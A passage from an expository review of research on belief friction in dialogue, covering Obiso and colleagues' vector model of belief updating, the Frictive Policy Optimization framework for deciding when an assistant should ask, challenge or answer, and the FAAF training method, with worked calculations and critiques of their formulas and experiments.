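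Cosine similarity measures the fit between two vectors by the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the general version of the model, alignment is the similarity between a person's belief vector and the sum of the claim and the evidence:

$$\text{alignment}(\varphi, B, E) = \cos(\mathbf{v}_B,\; \mathbf{v}_\varphi + \mathbf{v}_E)$$

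The rule they used to update beliefs has no separate evidence term. If $\mathbf{b}$ is the person's belief vector and $\mathbf{c}$ is what someone else has just claimed, the new belief vector is

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + \min(\beta,\, \alpha s)\,\cos(\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{c})\;\mathbf{c}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the similarity is positive, −1 if negative and 0 if zero. Of the two friction coefficients, $\alpha$ sets how strongly a conflicting claim changes the belief, and $\beta$ limits how much an agreeing claim can reinforce it.

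The paper's worked case uses a dialogue written by GPT-4. A participant has said that the red and blue blocks both weigh 10 grams, and someone objects: "What if it's not 10 grams?", meaning the blue block. With both coefficients set to 1, the calculation is

$$\cos(\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{c}) = \frac{10 \times 0 + 10 \times (-10)}{\sqrt{200} \times 10} \approx -0.707$$

$$\mathbf{b}' = [10, 10, 0, 0, 0] + (-1)(-0.707)\,[0, -10, 0, 0, 0] \approx [10,\ 2.93,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0]$$

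Obiso and colleagues read the 2.93 as a degree of belief that the blue block has its correct weight, not as the participant's new estimate of that weight in grams. The participant is now much less sure that the blue block weighs 10 grams, and as sure as before about the weight of the red one.

### What the update rule gets wrong

The model is about resistance, but its update rule doesn't make people resist. The two minus signs in the worked case cancel, so the belief moves towards the claim, as it does whenever the similarity isn't zero. The belief moves further when the conflict is greater. If the participant had believed only that the blue block weighs 10 grams, the objection would have had a similarity of −1, the worst possible fit, and the entry for blue would have fallen to 0.

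A participant's other beliefs make this one harder to change, whether or not they are relevant to it. If a participant has settled on the right weights for all five blocks, [10, 10, 20, 30, 50], the same objection has a similarity of only −0.16, and the entry for blue falls to 8.4. Confidence about the yellow block has made the participant less responsive to an objection about the blue one.

Unfamiliar claims pose a different problem for the vector measure. Suppose a participant has a belief only about the red block and hears that the green one weighs 20 grams. The two vectors are at right angles, so the similarity is 0 and friction is 1. On the scale that counts worlds, a claim scores 1 when it is false in all of a person's worlds. On the vector scale, a directly contradicted claim can score up to 2, but Obiso and colleagues describe both near-zero and negative similarity as signs of high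 friction. Yet someone with no opinion about the green block might accept the claim at once.

The difference would matter to an assistant, because a patient who has never heard of ketones may need only a short explanation, while one who is sure that infections can't affect them may need evidence. Under the update rule, the first patient can't learn anything, because a claim with zero similarity leaves the belief vector unchanged. In the experiment, Obiso and colleagues avoided this by starting the entries for the four unknown blocks at random values between 0 and 10.

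Some contradictions count as agreement. The paper represents the claim that the yellow block weighs less than 40 grams by a number just under 40. For a participant who believes the block weighs 50 grams, this claim has a similarity of 1 and no friction, although the claim and the belief can't both be true. Hearing the claim would strengthen the participant's belief.

The printed rule may also be incomplete. In another of the paper's examples, a person with the beliefs [10, 10, 20, 0, 0] hears [10, −10, 20, 0, 0] and ends up with [10, 3.33, 20, 0, 0]. The rule gives [16.67, 3.33, 33.33, 0, 0], so the researchers probably capped the entries without saying so.

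### The test on real conversations

Obiso and colleagues tested the model on recordings of the Weights Task, a dataset that researchers have also used to train models to intervene. *When Text and Speech are Not Enough* (Khebour, Brutti and colleagues, 2024) describes its ten groups of three students at Colorado State University. The students learned at the start that one block weighed 10 grams. Every group found the correct weights: 10 grams for red and blue, 20 for green, 30 for purple and 50 for yellow. The recordings last 17 minutes on average.

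The test used the four groups, out of ten, that had full annotations of each participant's expressed beliefs. In each group, the researchers modelled only the person who spoke least, so that most of the belief changes would come from other people's remarks. They applied the update rule to each remark by someone else, and entered a weight directly into the belief vector when the modelled participant stated or accepted it.

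They then used ridge regression, a kind of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, to predict five weights from the quiet participant's final vector. They fitted it to three groups, tested it on the fourth, and repeated the process 100 times with new random starting values. They also tried using the last few belief vectors instead of only the final one. The table shows the average error in grams.

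| Belief vectors used | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final one only | 2.6 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Last two | 1.9 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Last three | 4.4 | 2.9 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| Last four | 5.2 | 2.4 | 17.5 | 3.1 |

For comparison, guessing the average weight of 24 grams for every block gives an error of about 15 by the same measure. Most of the results are far better than that. The exception was Group 4, whose conversation was shorter and contained fewer updates. With four vectors, the predictions for this group were worse than the guess.

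The yellow block usually caused the most error. Obiso and colleagues suggest that claims about it met high friction, but they also note that the groups worked out its weight last and said less about it. It is also the heaviest block, so a 10% error is 5 grams for yellow and only 1 gram for red. These other factors could explain the larger error even if nobody resisted a claim.

The researchers tried friction coefficients from 0.01 to 100 and got the best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 2$, which weights a conflicting claim 2.5 times as heavily as an agreeing one. With these values and no cap, the objection in the worked case would lower the entry for blue to −25.4. When the regression used four vectors, the error was high at the lowest coefficients, fell sharply as the coefficients increased, and sometimes rose slightly again at very high ones.

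Obiso and colleagues conclude that moderate friction is best, because they take the lowest coefficients to describe a listener who believes everything. In the printed rule, however, coefficients near zero mean that other people's claims have almost no effect. The comparison therefore suggests that a model should account for what the others say, but it doesn't show that a listener with friction is more realistic than a gullible one. The researchers also chose the coefficients using the same four groups on which they report the errors, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new groups.

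### Why small errors prove little

All four groups had the same correct answer, so a program could get a perfect score without using the conversations. It would be trained on the list [10, 10, 20, 30, 50] for three groups and predict the same list for the fourth. An ordinary ridge regression with a constant term would do this. The reported errors are above zero, so the researchers presumably left the constant term out. In that case, the small errors mainly show that the quiet participants' final vectors were similar across groups. This is unsurprising because the participants had solved the same puzzle, especially since the researchers copied the participants' statements into the vectors.

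The paper doesn't compare its model with other methods, on the grounds that the model has no direct competitors. But the researchers could have used a simple baseline, such as recording the last weight anyone stated for each block. This would represent a listener who believes everything, and it might well do better than the model, because every group ended with the right answers.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the quiet participants believed. The groups submitted their answers together, so the recordings don't show each person's view separately. Obiso and colleagues infer beliefs from behaviour, on the assumption that people believe what they say, do and see. But people can accept a claim without believing it, as Stalnaker's definition of common ground allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scientist who accepts a working hypothesis in the hope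 of proving it false. In the Weights Task, someone might say "okay, twenty" just to move on to the next block, and the model would record a belief that the person didn't hold.

The recordings may also contain too little disagreement to test a theory of resistance. Khebour and colleagues annotated all ten groups and found moves that affected common ground in only 271 of 1,822 utterances. Of these, 195 were statements, 61 acceptances and 15 doubts. Trained annotators agreed only moderately about such labels (a kappa of 0.50).

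### Better ways to check a measure of belief

Khebour and colleagues had already used a more demanding test on the same recordings. Their program labelled each relevant remark as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt and updated the three stores. Throughout the conversation, they compared the stores' contents with those derived from human labels, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. When given human annotations of what each remark claimed, the program scored between 0.60 and 1.00 on EBank and FBank combined, depending on the group, and between 0 and 0.79 on FBank alone. It usually identified which claims had come up, but was much worse at identifying which ones the group had accepted.

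Even this test compares a program with annotators who could not directly observe what the participants believed. Other researchers have looked for outside evidence. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026) studies groups that build a structure together, and checks predictions of their common ground against what they have built after each turn. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) examines chat logs in which people help each other with technical problems. It finds that disruptions caused by differing beliefs and assumptions, which it calls "conversational friction", correlate significantly with whether the task succeeds.

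Later work on epistemic alignment changes what the measure compares. Zhu and colleagues compare what two participants take the same expression to mean, and Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy score harmful friction (F−) and useful friction (F+) separately.

The most direct way to measure this fit is to ask people what they believe. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people rated their agreement with a statement on each of three topics, such as whether drugs like Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. They then read three messages about each topic and rated their agreement again, which gave 1,173 belief updates.

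Such data could test Obiso and colleagues' central idea if researchers also measured how well each message fitted the reader's beliefs. If friction is resistance, people should change their minds less when a message conflicts more with their beliefs. The update rule implies the opposite, because under it a belief moves furthest when a claim contradicts it completely.

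## When is it better to ask or challenge than to answer?

Even with an accurate measure of friction, an assistant would still have to decide what to do next. If a warning about ketones fits badly with what the patient believes, the assistant could give it anyway, ask a question first or leave it out. Frictive Policy Optimization (FPO), the framework Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy set out in 2026, treats this as a decision with benefits and drawbacks. They use "epistemic alignment" for a model's ability to manage uncertainty, prevent errors of belief and control its commitments over a conversation.

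### Five actions

At each turn, the assistant can choose from five actions. Suppose someone asks it to book a train to Newcastle for a ten o'clock meeting.

- **Answer:** it books a train.
- **Clarify:** it asks which day the meeting is.
- **Verify:** it checks that the meeting really starts at ten, because an earlier message said eleven.
- **Redirect:** it explains that no train arrives in time and suggests travelling the night before.
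- **Refuse:** it declines to book a child's ticket for an adult.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy count challenging a false assumption as a form of verification or redirection rather than a separate action. Vague hedging reduces no risk, so it doesn't count as an intervention.

An assistant can be right to ask a question and still ask a useless one, so failures are easier to locate when it chooses whether to answer, ask or challenge before it chooses the wording.

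*Frictive Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Interactions* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2025) describes an earlier, cruder version of the framework, which added a reward for friction itself, such as how far a reply challenges assumptions. This reward can favour delay for its own sake, and more friction doesn't seem to mean better conversations. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) examines dialogues in which two people with different views of a pattern of dots had to agree on one dot. The number of questions didn't predict success, and the failed dialogues were longer and contained more hedging. Harder patterns could explain both the hedging and the failures, but the result gives no reason to reward friction in general. The 2026 version of the framework separates useful friction from harmful friction and penalises the assistant for interrupting.

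### The rule for asking

The assistant should maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \big(R_{\mathrm{task}}(h_t,a_t,y_t) - \lambda\, C(a_t) - \eta\, \mathcal{R}(b_t,h_t,a_t,y_t)\big)\Big]$$

- $h_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $y_t$ is the wording.
- $R_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the immediate usefulness of what the assistant produces.
- $C$ is the cost of the interruption, such as the user's time. It is zero for an answer.
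- $\mathcal{R}$ is the risk, or the expected harm from misunderstandings, errors and breaches of safety or ethical norms. It is an average over the ways things might be, weighted by the assistant's own beliefs, $b_t$.
- $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are the weights on cost and risk, and $\gamma$ makes later turns count for less.

To compare asking with answering, subtract one total from the other. Let $\Delta R$ be the task reward from asking minus the task reward from answering, including all later turns, and let $\rho$ be the expected risk that follows each action. Then

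$$V_{\mathrm{ask}} - V_{\mathrm{answer}} = \Delta R - \lambda C + \eta\,(\rho_{\mathrm{answer}} - \rho_{\mathrm{ask}})$$

If $\Delta R$ is zero, asking is better whenever

$$\lambda C < \eta\,(\rho_{\mathrm{answer}} - \rho_{\mathrm{ask}})$$

The assistant should ask a question when the question's weighted cost is less than the weighted fall in expected risk. Suppose a question has a cost of 0.2 with a weight of 1, and it lowers the expected risk from 0.6 to 0.1, with a weight of 0.5. The weighted fall in risk is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so the assistant should ask. With these weights, it should ask whenever a question of this cost lowers the risk by more than 0.4.

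Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy state only the last inequality, which leaves out $\Delta R$. Their own objective includes task reward, so the inequality is a valid rule only if asking and answering lead to the same long-run task reward. Otherwise, it must include $\Delta R$. In the example, asking is better by 0.05. If the delay made the eventual answer worth 0.1 less, the assistant should answer at once. If the question instead raised the chance of completing a task worth 1 from 70% to 90%, asking would be better by 0.25, but developers would have to make sure that the risk term didn't count the same failures again.

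The rule also assumes that the question lowers the risk. If the chatbot asks the woman in London "Do you mean next Friday?", she will say yes, and the misunderstanding will remain.

### Simpler rules, and what people do

Decision theorists have a standard way to value a question that needs no separate risk term. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants. If $b$ is what the assistant believes about the user's wishes, $b_u$ is what it would believe after hearing reply $u$ to question $q$, and $\mathrm{EU}$ is the expected usefulness of an action, then

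$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b_u)\big] - \max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b)$$

The assistant should ask when this value exceeds the loss from asking. Take the ambiguous request from earlier, which 70% of users mean as A and 30% as B. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, answering for A is worth 0.4 on average. A clear reply would raise that to 1, so the question is worth 0.6. If the loss from asking is 0.2, the assistant should ask here, and in similar cases whenever it is less than 90% sure of the meaning. If a wrong answer were worth −10, that threshold would rise to about 98%.

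*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proves a matching result for robots that receive unclear instructions. Asking is optimal exactly when the reply lowers the expected loss from the decision by more than the loss from asking. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, ranging from guessing games to online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

An assistant can also act first and let the user correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, which simulates the user's next message to compare asking with acting. When users could correct its answers, a small version of REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. However, language models played the users, and corrections help only when people notice mistakes in time.

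People follow something like these rules. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had participants rate how likely they were to ask for clarification in situations such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Ratings were about 20 points higher, out of 100, with two cabinets than with one. They were also somewhat higher when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. But adding a third cabinet made no difference, although it makes a wrong guess more likely. People seem to respond mainly to whether they are unsure, and less to how unsure they are.

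### Scoring a reply

Nobody can observe the true risk of a reply, so Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy replace it with a score that developers can compute. The score subtracts harmful friction from useful friction:

$$F = F^+ - F^-$$

$$F^- = w_1\,\mathrm{Unc} + w_2\,\mathrm{Contr} + w_3\,\mathrm{Haz} + w_4\,\mathrm{ValConf}, \qquad F^+ = w_5\,\mathrm{InfoGain}$$

The weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ are unspecified. For example, suppose the chatbot assigns equal probability to 27 March and 3 April as the date the woman in London means.

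**Miscalibration** is the gap between the confidence a reply expresses and the chance that it is right:

$$\mathrm{Unc} = \big|\,\mathrm{conf}(y \mid h) - \mathrm{acc}(y,h)\,\big|$$

If the chatbot sounds 95% sure that the banks will be open but has only a 50% chance of being right, this part is 0.45.

**Contradiction** measures how strongly the reply conflicts with the conversation so far. A language model trained to spot contradictions gives a rating, $\mathrm{NLI}$, and only the part above a threshold $\tau$ counts:

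$$\mathrm{Contr} = \max\{0,\ \mathrm{NLI}(y,h) - \tau\}$$

If a chatbot has said that British banks close on Good Friday, it would get a penalty for then saying that the user's bank will be open that day.

**Hazard** is the severity of any breach of safety rules, policy or law, and zero if there is none:

$$\mathrm{Haz} = \mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{haz}}(h,y) \times \mathrm{severity}(h,y)$$

Telling a patient with type 1 diabetes to stop taking insulin would score very high.

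**Value conflict** measures how far a reply shifts the probabilities of what the user might want, $\iota$, by committing to one interpretation:

$$\mathrm{ValConf} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\iota \mid h)\,\|\,P(\iota \mid h,y)\big)$$

If a reply about 27 March moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10, this part is 0.51. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy call such a reply "silent intent fixing" because the model picks an interpretation without asking. Zhu and colleagues use the same phrase in *Mind the Gap* for silent divergence between two participants. The formula makes sense only if the second set of probabilities describes what the reply takes for granted, since the chatbot's own reply is no evidence of what she meant.

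**Information gain** is the expected fall in the assistant's uncertainty, which it measures by the entropy $H$ of its beliefs:

$$\mathrm{InfoGain} = \mathbb{E}\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big]$$

When two dates are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats. Asking "Do you mean the 27th or 3 April?" should reduce it to zero, an information gain of 0.69 nats.

With every weight set to 1, the question scores far higher than the confident reply (0.69 against −0.96). But asking which of two equally likely banks she uses would also score 0.69, because information gain doesn't distinguish useful facts from useless ones. Both banks keep the same holidays, so her answer would change nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, these methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR and reached similar accuracy.

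### Why a challenge can score worse than silence

The score works much better for questions than for challenges. Suppose the woman tells the chatbot, "My bank is open on 3 April. Which bus should I take?" The chatbot has information that this date is Good Friday. Accurate bus directions would still have an $F^-$ of zero, because they are calibrated, harmless and consistent with the conversation so far, and she has made her wishes clear.

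Telling her that the bank will be closed contradicts her message, so it can raise $F^-$. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy intend $F^-$ to catch replies that conflict with earlier commitments, but their formula compares the reply with the whole conversation, including the user's mistakes. The correction also adds no information gain, because it changes her beliefs and not the chatbot's, so the score favours sending her to the closed bank.

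None of the score's five parts measures whether the user's beliefs are true. Four concern the assistant's confidence, consistency, safety and uncertainty, and the fifth, value conflict, concerns what the user wants. The original objective is more flexible because its risk term can include the chance that a user acts on a false belief. To do the same, the score would need a part for errors the assistant leaves uncorrected, and it would have to stop penalising replies for contradicting a false claim.

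### Four ways to train with the score

The four training methods in FPO use the score at different points. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, FAR and FTR improved decisions about when to intervene, while FPP failed.

**Friction-Augmented Rewards (FAR)** add the score to the reward for each reply:

$$R' = R_{\mathrm{task}} + \alpha\, g(\mathrm{Risk})\, F - \beta\, C$$

The gate $g$ is close to 0 when the estimated risk is low and close to 1 when it is high, so the score matters only in risky situations. Suppose the confident reply about bank hours has a task reward of 1, the question has a task reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.2, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. When $g$ is 0.9, the total reward is 0.42 for the question and 0.14 for the confident reply. When $g$ is 0.1, it is −0.13 for the question and 0.90 for the reply.

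The gate prevents needless questions, but it also weakens the penalty for harmful replies. If the risk estimate misses the ambiguity about the date, training barely penalizes a confident mistake. Such an estimate is most likely to miss a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed.

**Friction Preference Pairing (FPP)** uses the score to build preference pairs. The model writes several replies to the same conversation, and the preferred reply in each pair must have a higher $F^+$ and a lower $F^-$ than the other. Training then makes the preferred reply more likely, much as in DPO, although the loss as printed omits the comparison with the starting model. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) describes its training method as a form of FPP.

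The pairing rule almost never favors a direct answer, because an answer yields almost no information gain and even a pointless question can't yield less than zero, so the answer rarely has the higher $F^+$. The pairs can therefore teach a model to ask, but they can hardly ever teach it that a question was unnecessary. The rule also doesn't account for the disruption of interrupting the user. To create pairs in which the answer is preferred, Zhu and colleagues had to define a separate $F^+$ for answers.

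**Group-Relative Frictive Ranking (GRFR)** scores whole dialogues. The model plays out several conversations from the same starting point. In Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy's example, a person says "Place the red block on the tall stack next to the blue one", but there are two tall stacks and two blue blocks. In one version the assistant asks which stack and then places the block correctly. In another it guesses wrong and has to repair the mistake, and in another it hesitates so often that the work stalls. Each dialogue gets the score

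$$S(\tau) = \sum_{t}\big(R_{\mathrm{task}} - \lambda C - \eta\,\mathcal{R}\big) + \mu \sum_t F$$

Training then encourages the dialogues that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. If the three score 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1, the average is 0.4, so the model learns to act more like the assistant in the 0.8 and 0.5 dialogues. Training can therefore reward a question for benefits that come several turns later. But the formula includes the true risk $\mathcal{R}$, which $F$ is meant to replace because developers can't observe it. They would have to estimate $\mathcal{R}$ from later outcomes or drop it from the formula.

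**Friction-Conditioned Trust Regions (FTR)** limit how far training may move the model from its starting point, and relax the limit where the risk is high:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid h)\big) \le \epsilon_0 + \kappa\,\mathrm{Risk}(h)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model. With $\epsilon_0 = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.4$, the limit is 0.1 in a conversation with no risk and 0.3 in one with a risk of 0.5. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy allow larger changes when the risk is higher, whereas engineers usually allow smaller ones. They do this because their risk estimate measures how badly the starting model is likely to behave, and keeping close to it would preserve the bad behaviour. A looser limit leaves the model as much room to guess more boldly as to ask more often, so FTR also needs a reward or good example replies to set the direction of change.

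### Does the score rank replies as the true risk does?

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy assume that $F^-$ ranks replies in the same order as the true risk does, though they don't claim that the two are equal. They argue that minimising $F^-$ then leads to the same behaviour as minimising the true risk.

Ordering the risks correctly isn't enough for the paper's own rule, which compares the size of the fall in risk with the penalty for asking a question. Suppose $F^-$ is always the square of the true risk, which preserves the order. In the earlier example, the risk falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so $F^-$ falls from 0.36 to 0.01. At a weight of 0.5, the fall in $F^-$ is worth 0.175, less than the penalty of 0.2, so an assistant using $F^-$ would answer. It should ask, because the fall in true risk is worth 0.25.

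Ranking replies by $F^-$ can also put them in the wrong order. The bus directions have a lower $F^-$ than the correction but carry a higher risk of a wasted trip. Confident misunderstandings are another likely exception. If the chatbot is almost certain that the woman means 27 March, its reply barely shifts the probabilities of what she wants, contradicts nothing and breaks no safety rule. Only measuring miscalibration could reveal the problem, and that requires an independent estimate of whether the reply is right. If the chatbot makes this estimate itself, it will probably repeat its mistake.

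Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that $F^-$ is higher when people misunderstand each other. In conversations about mismatched maps, it averaged 0.39 where the participants had misunderstood each other and 0.19 where they had not yet settled what an expression meant. But their version of $F^-$ depends only on the situation, so it gives every possible reply in a given situation the same score. Their test shows that $F^-$ can help identify risky moments, but it doesn't show that $F^-$ can rank an assistant's possible replies.

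### Is a combined score hard to game?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people optimise for it. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy argue that a score with several parts resists this, because a model that exploits one part will usually lose on another. In their example, a model that writes bland text to avoid contradictions would lose points on information gain or value conflict.

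The formulas don't penalize a vague reply such as "Opening hours can vary." It commits to no interpretation, so its value conflict is zero, and it only misses the bonus for providing information. Its total is about zero, which is higher than the confident reply's −0.96 and equal to the score of a perfectly calibrated, correct answer to a clear question. A model could score even higher by asking an irrelevant question. Only the task reward and the penalty for interrupting discourage these replies, and neither is part of $F$.

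Another weakness of adding the parts together is that a large gain on one can make up for a loss on another. If the same language model estimates all the parts, the estimates may also be wrong together.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy add that FPP and GRFR are harder to exploit because they use only the order of the scores. That is true of FPP's pairs but not of GRFR, which compares each score with the group's average. Cubing the three dialogues' scores would give 0.512, 0.125 and −0.001. The order would stay the same, but the middle dialogue would now fall below the average of 0.212, and training would discourage it. They concede that a model might learn to game the score without reducing the true risk, but they report no experiment on how easily this happens.

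### Do safety hazards belong in the score?

An assistant has to consider danger when deciding whether to refuse a request, but a measure of how well it understands its user should not include danger. An assistant and a poisoner could understand each other perfectly, and an assistant could badly misunderstand a harmless question about bank hours.

Combining hazard and misreading of users in one score makes the score hard to interpret. If a developer trains a model to refuse more dangerous requests, its average $F^-$ will fall even if it misreads its users as often as before. Reporting hazard separately would avoid this, and hazard could still inform the decision.

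Hazard has also meant different things in different uses. In the blocks example, it means the chance of spoiling the structure, which endangers no one. For conversations about maps, Zhu and colleagues define it as the risk that someone acts confidently on a misinterpretation. For example, a person following directions might pass the wrong landmark, and both speakers then build on the error. This definition concerns the participants' beliefs, but it overlaps with miscalibration, so the score could count a confident mistake twice. The score would also have no term for physical danger, which an assistant advising a patient about insulin would still need.

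## Can a model be trained to respond to conflicting beliefs?

Developers can use a friction score to judge which of two interventions is better, but a model still has to learn to write good ones. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (FAAF) trains an assistant to join a group solving a problem together. Zhu and colleagues call it the first empirical implementation of frictive policy optimisation. The assistant prompts members to re-examine their beliefs when these conflict, rather than giving them the answer, so the alignment involved is mainly among the members.

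One of the test problems is the Wason card task, a reasoning puzzle from the 1960s. A group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The group must choose only the cards that can test the rule. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

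A frictive state arises when participants hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task. Suppose Ana wants to turn over the 4 and Tom thinks this is pointless. The assistant might ask, "What could be on the back of the 4 that would break the rule?" The question is neutral, but trying to answer it should settle the dispute. If Ana and Tom both wanted to turn over the A and the 4, there would be no frictive state, although both would be wrong.

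### Two policies and one loss

The researchers describe the training problem as a game between two policies. One, $\pi_\phi$, reads the conversation $x$ and writes a description of the conflict, $\phi$. The other, $\pi_f$, reads both and writes an intervention, $f$. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\max_{\pi_f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[P(f \succ \phi \mid x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_f \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid \phi, x) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)\Big]$$

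Here $P(f \succ \phi \mid x)$ is the probability that an expert would prefer the intervention to leaving the conflict as it is. Training adjusts the intervention policy to raise the total and the description policy to lower it, which pushes the description policy towards conflicts that are hard for the intervention policy to improve. The KL terms have opposite signs so that each policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model.

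Developers don't need to play this game out. For any given description, the best intervention policy has the same form as in RLHF, and the researchers turn it around as in DPO. If $f_w$ is the preferred intervention in a pair and $f_l$ the rejected one, then

$$P(f_w \succ \phi \mid x) - P(f_l \succ \phi \mid x) = \beta\,\Delta R$$

$$\Delta R = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_w \mid \phi, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_w \mid \phi, x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_l \mid \phi, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_l \mid \phi, x)}$$

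$\Delta R$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred intervention when it can see the description. The researchers add a matching term, $\Delta R'$, which leaves $\phi$ out, and train a single model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1 - \beta(\Delta R + \Delta R')\big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta = 10$, the loss on a pair starts at 1. It falls to 0.16 when both terms reach 0.03 and to zero when both reach 0.05, then rises to 0.36 when both reach 0.08. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows.

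The second term is supposed to represent the description policy, but its derivation has a gap. It relies on a lemma about the probability that the model keeps the conflict as it is. Under the lemma's assumptions, this probability is $\pi(\phi \mid x)$. The paper divides it by $\pi(f \mid x)$, and $\Delta R'$ comes entirely from that extra factor. Without it, only $\Delta R$ remains, so the second term needs experimental support.

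The target of 1 also rests on a strong assumption that an expert would always prefer the better intervention to leaving the conflict alone, and would never prefer the worse one. If the real probabilities of those preferences were 0.9 and 0.7, the target should be 0.2. The training pairs can't correct this because they only compare one intervention with another, never with leaving the conflict alone. For the same reason, they don't teach FAAF when not to intervene. The researchers leave open when to intervene and warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration.

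### GPT-4o's examples of good friction

The training data began with real conversations. DeliData contains text chats from 500 groups working on the card task. Each group made an average of 3.46 "probing" remarks, which prompt others to reason without adding new information. These make up about one in ten of the 17,110 utterances, though the researchers call them sparse. The researchers also annotated the ten recordings of people weighing blocks in the Weights Task and found about four natural friction interventions per group.

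To get enough examples, the researchers had GPT-4o read short stretches of conversation, describe the frictive state, write possible interventions and score them out of ten. They paired high-scoring interventions with low-scoring ones. On DeliData, they made more pairs by swapping each card for another of the same kind, such as one even number for another, for a total of 68,618. For the Weights Task, GPT-4o also wrote whole new conversations, which yielded 56,698 pairs. The researchers kept 4,299 pairs based on the original recordings for testing.

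GPT-4o applied the definition loosely in one of the published examples. The example describes one participant who has settled the weights of two blocks, has guessed a third and is unsure about the others. This is one person's uncertainty, not a contradiction between participants. The preferred intervention asks whether the purple block really fits the group's assumption that weights go up in tens, although the block weighs 30 grams and does fit. The question could still be useful, because the group can check on the scale, but GPT-4o's scores evidently reward prompting doubt even when the belief is true.

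Two people also judged 50 pairs from each task, choosing the intervention more likely to make the group reflect and move forward. The reported kappa was 0.92 for the cards and 0.58 for the blocks. These checks support the choice of better and worse interventions, but the judges read transcripts rather than taking part in the task.

### Does FAAF beat ordinary preference training?

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with FAAF and three other methods: PPO, DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which is related to DPO and also aims for a fixed gap. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's interventions with those of the fine-tuned reference model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's intervention overall, with the reported margins of error.

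| Method | DeliData | Simulated Weights Task | Original Weights Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.9% ± 1.5 | 73.6% ± 1.5 | 76.0% ± 4.3 |
| IPO | 70.1% ± 1.4 | 83.0% ± 1.3 | 82.0% ± 3.8 |
| DPO | 70.8% ± 1.4 | 82.9% ± 1.3 | 89.0% ± 3.1 |
| FAAF | 75.7% ± 1.4 | 91.5% ± 0.9 | 90.9% ± 2.9 |

FAAF clearly outperforms DPO on DeliData and the simulated conversations. On the original recordings, the only test with real speech about the blocks, the gap between them is 1.9 points, well within the margins of error. GPT-4o also rated DPO's interventions on these recordings as more actionable, with a win rate of 92.0% compared with 81.8% for FAAF.

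GPT-4o had written and scored the training examples, so a model that learned GPT-4o's preferences would do well when GPT-4o was the judge. The researchers argue that comparing two replies directly reduces this bias, but it can't remove a preference for the kind of intervention GPT-4o would write itself. No group heard these interventions, so the win rates measure how promising an intervention looks in writing. The researchers left studies with human users for future work.

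Like DPO, FAAF learns from preference pairs, so the experiments can't show that preference training is the wrong approach. They can only show whether it works better with a description of the participants' beliefs, and the comparison with DPO is a poor test of that because every method's training data included the descriptions.

A better test is the ablation, in which the researchers removed one of the two terms from FAAF's loss. A small reward model, trained on the same preference pairs, compared each version with five baselines: DPO, IPO, PPO, the reference model and the original Llama. These are the average win rates across the five baselines.

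| Version of FAAF | DeliData | Simulated Weights Task | Original Weights Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the description ($\Delta R'$ only) | 73.6% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| With the description ($\Delta R$ only) | 73.6% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
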